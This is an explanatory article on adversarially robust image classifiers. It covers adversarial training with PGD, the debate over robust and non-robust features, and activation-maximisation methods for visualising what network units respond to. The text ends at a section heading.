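# Robust feature extractors and the visualisation methods that show what robust networks learn

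## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

A robust feature extractor is a neural network whose internal features change little when its input changes slightly. Most work on the subject concerns image recognition, where the term usually refers to the inner part of a classifier that went through adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered picture. Researchers developed this method to defend against attackers, but it also interests people who study what networks learn. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, reported that an image optimised to activate one of a robust network's features tends to show recognisable objects or textures, whereas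 an ordinary network produces abstract patterns or something close to noise. It is still unclear how much such images reveal about the way a network classifies, and the answer depends partly on how networks become robust and what they lose in the process.

### From pixels to a class label

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a score for each class in a fixed set. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size, has three colour values per pixel, so $d = 150{,}528$. Most code rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes them through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from earlier in the network, then applies a simple non-linear function to that sum to produce its activation. In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the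 image, so its activation is a map of numbers rather than a single number.

The representation $R(x)$ is the vector of activations in the penultimate layer, $k$ numbers with $k$ usually far smaller than $d$. Everything up to that layer is the feature extractor, and each coordinate of $R(x)$ is a feature, meaning simply a function from the image to a real number. On top sits a linear classifier, which gives class $c$ the score

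$$s_c(x) = w_c \cdot R(x) + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is a vector of $k$ weights and $b_c$ a constant. The highest score wins. Since this last step can only weigh the features and add them up, the feature extractor has to do all the more complicated work of recognition. That is why people who want to understand a classifier look at $R(x)$.

Training uses a loss $\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$, a number that is large when the network, with weights $\theta$, gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how to change the network to reduce the loss. The input gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ holds the weights fixed and shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the image's 150,528 colour values. It has the same shape as the image, so it can be displayed as a picture. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar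 and colleagues, 2018) does this to show which pixels most strongly affect a prediction. Attacks, adversarial training and most of the visualisation methods use input gradients.

Most experiments on robust features use the network ResNet-50 and two datasets, ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers, and its representation has 2,048 coordinates, each the average of one channel's map. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation, so Tsipras and colleagues built the smaller Restricted ImageNet by grouping similar classes into nine super-classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The dog super-class alone covers 118 of the original classes. Telling a dog from a frog is much easier than telling two breeds of terrier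 apart, so a result on Restricted ImageNet may not hold on the full dataset. Engstrom and colleagues show their main results on the restricted version and repeat the inversion and visualisation experiments on full ImageNet in an appendix, where the pictures are nearly identical.

### Small perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, too small to matter to a person, that makes the network misclassify $x + \delta$. Networks with ordinary training have almost no resistance to such changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 that classified 76.13% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.13% when an attacker could perturb each image slightly.

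"Slightly" needs a measure, and the field mostly uses two. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation $\delta$ may have, so the allowed set is $\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$, where $p$ is 2 or ∞.

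Image files usually store a colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, common on ImageNet, lets every value change by up to 4 levels, or 1.6% of the range, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 124 to 132. The ℓ2 budget of 3.0 in the experiment above limits the overall size of the change across the image, with values measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a change of this size moves each value by about 0.0077, or 2 levels. Concentrated in a few pixels, it can turn three black pixels white (nine values each change by 1, and $\sqrt{9} = 3$).

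A perturbation can stay within either of these budgets and exceed the other. Moving every value by 4 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the ℓ2 budget, while the three white pixels far exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Calling a network "robust" therefore means little without specifying the norm and the size of the budget. Budgets vary between papers, even for the same norm and dataset. Tsipras and colleagues trained their ℓ2 networks on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 1, a third of what Engstrom and colleagues later used.

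Both norms measure visual similarity only crudely. A small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ change nearly always leaves a photograph looking the same, but so can a large one. For example, shifting a picture by a few pixels makes no difference to a viewer but can produce a very large ℓ2 distance. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose approach most later robust training followed, adopted the ℓ∞ norm and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future work.

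### Training against the worst case

Standard training looks for the weights that minimise the expected loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)\big].$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the expectation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

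The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. Mądry and colleagues liked this form because a small inner maximum for an image guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image. The loss, as a function of the perturbation, has many separate peaks, and finding the highest one exactly is impractical for a large network. They approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which increases the loss here, despite its name. One training step runs as follows.

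1. Draw a random perturbation $\delta$ within the budget and add it to the training image.
2. Compute the input gradient at $x + \delta$ and take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget the step uses only the signs of the gradient, $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$, so every value moves by the same amount. With an ℓ2 budget it uses the gradient scaled to length 1.
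3. If $\delta$ now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For ℓ∞ this means cutting each coordinate off at $\pm\varepsilon$, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole vector to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $K$ times.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, still with the correct label $y$, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

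With a budget of 4 levels and a step of 2, the random start might move a colour value from 120 to 123. If the gradient there is positive, the step moves it to 125, and the projection brings it back to 124. Engstrom and colleagues used seven steps of length 0.5 with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, so the perturbation could travel 3.5 in total, slightly more than the radius of the allowed ball.

PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not provably the worst one, so the guarantee is only as strong as the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images from two small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would find perturbations with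 much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. They reported 46% accuracy under attack for their best CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published defences, lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Other defences did much worse. One from 2020 has 91.03% accuracy on unperturbed images and 0.00% under attack. AutoAttack can also overestimate a model's robustness. The accuracy of one entry near the top of the leaderboard falls from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model.

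Randomised smoothing is the other common way to make a classifier robust. It adds different random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. The margin of that vote gives an ℓ2 radius within which, with high statistical confidence, no perturbation changes the answer. This radius is a certificate of robustness, which PGD training does not provide.

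### What robustness costs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under attack. In 2019, the robust ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues had a clean accuracy on ImageNet 18 percentage points below that of its standard counterpart. The loss on Restricted ImageNet was under 6 points.

Later networks do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong robust ImageNet classifiers, ranging from a ResNet-101 to Swin-L, a transformer with nearly 200 million parameters. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, compared every RobustBench model with standard models. The 30 ImageNet entries score on average 8.52 points below standard networks of the same architecture, though individual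 differences range from 20.51 points below to 0.39 above.

| Network | Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 76.13% | 0.13% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 57.90% | 35.16% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 98.01% | 4.74% | Engstrom and colleagues |
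| Robust ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 92.39% | 81.91% | Engstrom and colleagues |
| Robust ResNet-101 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Robust Swin-L | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Mean of 30 robust models | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | Bunzel |

The average gap of 8.52 points is probably an underestimate, because for many architectures Bunzel took the standard accuracy from the original training recipe and not from later recipes, which give higher accuracy. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these figures are current only in the sense that nobody has added better ones to the list. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel puts the average gap at 7.59 points for more closely matched architectures. The top RobustBench entry as of April 2026 has 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.10 points below the listed standard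 model's 94.78%, but the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first input number equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of $n$ further numbers is random noise of variance 1 around a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is tiny. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average identifies the class more than 99% of the time once $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who can change every number by up to $2\eta$ can shift the means of the noisy numbers to $-\eta y$, so that their average indicates the wrong class, but can barely change the first number, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier with error rate $e$ on clean inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$. With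 $p = 0.95$ that is $19e$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much training data there is.

The theorem does not show that photographs behave this way. In the same paper, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, but lowered it as the training set grew. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, so much of the early loss in clean accuracy seems to have come from the architectures and training recipes of the time.

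The other drawback of adversarial training is its computing time. Ordinary training needs one forward pass (to compute the scores) and one backward pass (to compute the gradients) per batch of images, and each PGD step adds one more of each. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, lists 11 forward and 11 backward passes for ten-step PGD. The steps cannot run in parallel because each one starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) makes this point and proposes an alternative.

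The measured slowdown from adversarial training can be smaller than the number of passes suggests. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a ResNet-50 at 19.25 seconds per epoch with standard training and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD, which is 6.4 times as long rather than 21. Network size can add further computation, because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images alone.

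## What makes a feature robust

Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on perturbed images but does not directly constrain its individual features, so "robust feature" needs a separate definition. Researchers use "robust" to describe a pattern in the data, a single unit or a whole feature extractor, and robustness in one sense does not guarantee robustness in the others.

### Patterns, units and extractors

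A pattern in the data is robust if it still indicates the class after an attacker has perturbed the image. A dog's outline survives a change of 4 levels in every colour value, but a faint texture that also correlates with dogs may not. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) define a pattern as a set of images, such as all images that contain a stop sign. They use "feature" only for what a classifier computes from an image.

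A unit is robust in a purely numerical sense if no perturbation within the budget changes its activation much, meaning that $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|$ stays small whenever $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Checking this does not require labels.

For a whole extractor, or any layer $g$ of a network, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, used the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2\big]}.$$

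A layer's stability can be measured by dividing how far an attacker can move its output for a typical image by the distance between its outputs for two random images. The division is needed because scaling the activations down shrinks the first distance without making the network more robust. A ratio near 0 means the layer is stable, and a ratio of 1 means that a small perturbation can move the output as far as swapping the photograph for another one. Among ImageNet networks, the first few layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, two older architectures, were almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet-50. Their later layers were not, and despite their stable early layers, their predictions were not much more robust than those of a standard ResNet.

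Stability alone does not make a feature useful. A unit that returns 7 for every image is perfectly stable but contains no information. A unit that averages all colour values is a less extreme case. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can change its output by at most 0.016, but a photograph's brightness gives little indication of whether it shows a cat or a dog. A definition that picks out useful features therefore has to involve the labels.

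### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) gives the standard definitions. They cover two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and assume that every feature $f$ has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. This excludes constant features and prevents rescaling from changing the result.

A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

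$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays correlated when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its correlation with the label becomes negative under attack, so on average it indicates the wrong class.

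A feature is robust if it is both stable and useful. If no allowed perturbation moves a ρ-useful feature by more than $s$, its correlation under attack is at least $\rho - s$. The average-brightness unit is not robust because its ρ is close to zero even without an attack.

Most real datasets have more than two classes, and the two-class definition does not extend to them automatically. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) calls a feature for class $c$ robust if it remains correlated with $c$ after a small adversarial perturbation, and non-robust if it becomes correlated with some other class instead.

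### An example with 10,001 numbers

The artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy illustrates the definitions. Suppose that one input number equals the label with probability 0.95, as before, and 10,000 noisy numbers each have mean 0.04 times the label and variance 1. Each noisy number has a usefulness of only 0.04, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean of that average is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

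An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.08 can turn every mean of 0.04 into −0.04, so a classifier that uses the average is then wrong 99.997% of the time. The same attack moves the single number from 1 to 0.92, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses it is still 95% accurate.

Nothing in ordinary training favours the single number. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, reaches over 99% clean accuracy on such data but under 1% robust accuracy. After adversarial training, the same classifier reaches 95% on both measures, against any ℓ∞ perturbation budget below 1.

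These roles depend on the norm. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives an exact formula for linear features. If $f(x) = a\cdot x/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ and the inputs have mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma}.$$

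The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attacker and the Euclidean length of $a$ for an ℓ2 attacker. Each weight in the average is 1/10,000, so the weights sum to 1 but their Euclidean length is only 0.01. An ℓ∞ attacker can move the average by the whole budget, and an ℓ2 attacker can move it by a hundredth of the budget. The single number has one weight of 1, so either attacker can move it by the whole budget.

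| Feature | Quantity | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.08 | ℓ2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Correlation with label | 0.90 | 0.82 | −1.10 |
| Single number | Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of 10,000 | Correlation with label | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.49 |
| Average of 10,000 | Accuracy | 99.997% | 0.003% | 97.7% |

(Under attack the correlation can fall below −1, because the perturbed feature no longer has variance 1.)

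With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the single number is the non-robust feature and the average is the robust one, although the data are the same. The size of the budget also matters, since both features would count as robust against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a more general version for two classes that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. In their model, a standard classifier is more vulnerable the more the attacker's norm differs from the natural scale of the data. Along a direction in which the data barely vary, a step that is small in the attacker's norm is large on the scale the classifier uses. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive along the low-variance directions, even though they help classify clean data, and this effect grows as larger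 perturbations are allowed.

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the input someone decides should not matter. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set of perturbations depends on the domain, and mention rotations, translations and smooth deformations as alternatives to the usual norms. Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, a robust feature is roughly one that withstands changes people would overlook.

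### Training on robust features alone

Nobody can list the features of a photograph as they can the 10,001 numbers, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust features from non-robust ones. They then built new training sets that contain mostly one kind or the other.

The robust version of CIFAR-10 was made using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training image $x$, 1,000 gradient steps altered another, randomly chosen training image until its representation in the robust network matched that of $x$. This method, called representation inversion, is also used to visualise networks. The altered image gets the label of $x$, so features that the robust network uses still correlate with the label. Other features should mostly come from the random starting image, whose class is unrelated to the label. This assumes that the optimisation leaves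 those other features unchanged, which no one can check directly.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attack, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
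| Original CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to a robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the new training set produced robustness that it never produces on the original images. The control shows that the matching procedure alone does not produce this robustness. In checks with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different attack loss, accuracy at a budget of 0.25 fell by no more than 2 points.

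The new network is still much less robust than the robust network, with a robust accuracy of 21.85% at the larger budget, compared with 70.90%. Some of this gap comes from testing on ordinary photographs. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy is 62.49% on unseen images altered in the same way as its training images, but about 48% on the usual test set. The experiment supports the claim that the data contribute to adversarial vulnerability, but it does not show that the right data alone would make a network robust.

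### Training on images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed a CIFAR-10 image, say of a dog, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm until a standard network classified it as a frog, then labelled it "frog". To a person the image still obviously shows a dog, and the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels.

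The experiment assigned wrong labels in two ways. With random labels, the dog's visible features are almost unrelated to the label. With a fixed shift, each class gets the label of the next one in the list, so every dog is labelled a frog and every frog a horse. The shift is the harder test, because the visible features predict the training label perfectly but predict the wrong label at test time. A network that learned from a dog's ears and snout would call every test dog a frog.

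The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly when its training labels were random and 43.7% when they were shifted by a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%. Only the tiny perturbations linked the training images to their labels in a way that carries over to real photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that occur in real photographs of the labelled classes.

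Two checks further support this. The network trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer, such as "frog" for a dog, on only 16.2% of test images, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible animal. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to create the perturbations, correct answers dropped to 5.8% and shifted answers rose to 65.5%. Such small perturbations hardly affect a robust network's decisions, so they contained little to learn from.

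The same idea would explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example for one network to fool another. If both networks rely on the same non-robust features of the data, a perturbation that reverses those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

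### Are non-robust features real?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on this work, together with the authors' replies. Some commenters asked what the second network had learned from the mislabelled images.

Robust features may leak into the perturbations. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the budget lets an attacker change it by 0.1. An attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it, so a network could learn the feature from these small changes even though the original values are unrelated to the random labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with ten linear features that are provably robust. A classifier using only these features, trained on the randomly labelled images, reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compared this with an accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet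 result. The leak is a larger share of the 63.3% for CIFAR-10. With the fixed label shift, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% is therefore the more reliable figure, although a linear test could miss a more complicated leak.

In another comment, Eric Wallace treated the experiment as distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed in their reply. The second network can have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights, and they had already claimed that it copies features. It could not have performed well on new photographs unless those features were useful there.

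The formal definition is weaker than the experimental evidence. In his comment on non-robust features, Goh points out that a robust, useful feature can be mixed with one that is useless and easy to perturb. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust because it correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse it, yet neither part is both predictive and fragile. Such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-label result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real data and differs only on other inputs.

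Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples need not involve useful features at all. He searched for perturbations that fool one network $f$ into seeing a target class $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$ continue to see the true class $y$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x+\delta,\, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathcal{L}_{f_i}(x+\delta,\, y)\big].$$

With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, these perturbations fooled $f$ 99.3% of the time but a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the freshly trained network 82.5% of the time. In the shifted-label experiment, a new network trained on these perturbations also learned nothing useful. It classified 2.8% of the real test images correctly, compared with 33.2% for a network trained on PGD perturbations of the same size.

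He illustrates this with the toy task of telling all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9 on this task, but a ResNet-18 that has memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, fails on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The ResNet was still robust after one pass through the data, so the loss of robustness came from fitting the wrong labels.

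Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's bugs will therefore not remove the problem. This seems right, and it allows for other adversarial examples to come from bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the idea that networks store more features than a layer has dimensions.

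Non-robust features could respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the animal, or to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues argued that they respond to small parts, and called such features entangled with robust ones. They trained networks on mislabelled images like those above and tested them on images constructed to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, these networks should do no better than chance.

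The networks did better than chance, but not always by much. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels scored 21–23% on these test images. Those trained on shifted labels, which rule out most leakage, scored 11–14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The evidence is stronger on a 64 × 64 version of the nine-class ImageNet task, where networks trained on shifted labels scored 22–24% and chance is about 11%. The construction may also leave some unrelated non-robust features in the test images. Still, the result weakens the common view that non-robust features are meaningless noise. A perturbation may look like noise even when the feature it disturbs responds to part of an animal.

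Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised the most direct objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. All the experiments so far extract features from a classifier and then test them by training another classifier. They argued that if non-robust features were really informative, these features should also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of one image similar representations; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They trained each on images that carry only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations.

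Their measure divides this classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images, and takes the lowest result across the three methods and ordinary supervised training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original experiments, which used only supervised learning, the two scored almost the same, at 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between classifiers with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

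This limits what the mislabelled images show, but it does not overturn the result. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust features do so on photographs the network has never seen. Li and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring a feature to help with several tasks. Which standard makes a feature "real" is partly a matter of taste. Correlation with the label is the relevant standard for studying what a classifier relies on, because classifiers learn from nothing else. Usefulness across several tasks is a fairer test of whether features describe the content of images.

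Li and colleagues also retested the robust training set with AutoAttack. A network trained on it in the ordinary way had a robust accuracy of 12.37% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the three methods without labels produced almost no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.85%, and part of the difference may come from the choice of norm, since the ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 length of about 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.5 in the original test. But 21.85% was already low, and the retest adds to the doubt about whether robust features in the data can make a network robust without adversarial training.

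*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary, unperturbed test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and argues that non-robust features cause the standard networks' errors on them. If this is right, the features that raise a standard network's average accuracy also cause some of its mistakes.

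## How a unit is visualised by optimising an image

Activation maximisation investigates what a chosen unit responds to by searching for an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. Knowing that a feature is useful or robust does not provide this information. On standard networks, the search usually produces something like noise unless the researcher constrains it, and the constraints then influence how the image looks.

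### Climbing the gradient

The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image.

1. Choose a unit and write its activation as a single number $f(x)$.
2. Choose a starting image $x_0$, usually random noise but sometimes a photograph.
3. Choose a step size $\eta$ and a limit, which can be a number of steps, a maximum distance from $x_0$, or both.
4. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to every colour value and move the image along it: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x)$.
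5. Move any colour value outside the valid range back to the nearest valid one, and repeat the gradient step until the search reaches the limit.
6. Look at the final image and judge what it shows.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the method to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Zhu and Cangelosi take 1,000 optimisation steps per image, while Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, whose recipe became standard, take 2,560. The search finds a local maximum of the unit's activation near the starting image, which may not be the highest possible, so different starting images can give different pictures.

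Optimising an image to visualise a unit is almost the same procedure as a PGD attack, except that it raises one activation instead of the loss and usually lets the image change completely.

### What to maximise

A single neuron in a convolutional network responds to only part of the image, so a picture optimised for it shows a pattern only in that part. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* instead maximises the sum of a whole channel's responses at all positions. Each copy of a pattern adds to this sum, which probably explains why such pictures often repeat the same eye or feather.

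The target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of several units' activations. Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable pictures too, but less often than single units. *SALVE* (2025) instead maximises features found by a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction.

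To visualise an output class, one can maximise either the class score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Suppose three classes each have a score of 5, so each has a probability of 1/3. Raising the first class's score to 8 increases its probability to 91%, but so does lowering the other two scores to 2. An image that maximises the probability may therefore show little of the class. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising the score, though they mention that this could also be because the probability is harder to optimise.

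### Comparison with photographs

An easier method is to run the whole dataset through the network and display the photographs that activate the unit most. These are real images, and they can also be chosen to show the full range from weak to strong responses. But a photograph contains many things besides the one that activates the unit. If a unit responds to gravel, its top photographs may all contain lizards too. Optimisation favours a lizard only if it raises the activation, so it can separate causes from things that occur alongside them.

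A single optimised image can also mislead by showing only one of the things a unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one unit looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, and some of the new images had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to fur, and the photographs that activated it most included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Most careful work now shows optimised images and photographs side by side.

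### A linear unit

The simplest case shows what the method does to a unit whose workings are fully known. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$, and let the image move at most a distance $r$ from $x_0$ in ℓ2 norm. The gradient is $w$ everywhere, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best image is

$$x^* = x_0 + r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad f(x^*) = w\cdot x_0 + r\,\|w\|_2.$$

The picture is the starting image plus the weight vector $w$. If $w$ looks like noise, so does the picture, and more steps or a better optimiser will not change that.

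A unit whose optimised image looks like noise may still respond very little to noise in photographs. Suppose the unit's weights are $w = u + 3v$, where $u$ is a smooth pattern and $v$ a fine checkerboard, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Photographs contain much more smooth variation than fine variation, so suppose they vary independently along the two patterns, with a standard deviation of 10 along $u$ and 0.1 along $v$. The checkerboard then accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in the unit's response to photographs. Yet it makes up 90% of the squared length of the change in the optimised image, because that change depends only on the weights, not on how often each pattern occurs in photographs.

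A deep network is not linear, but its gradient plays the role of $w$ at each step. Engstrom and colleagues could easily raise a coordinate of a standard network's representation, but the images often still looked like the starting image.

### Where the fine patterns come from

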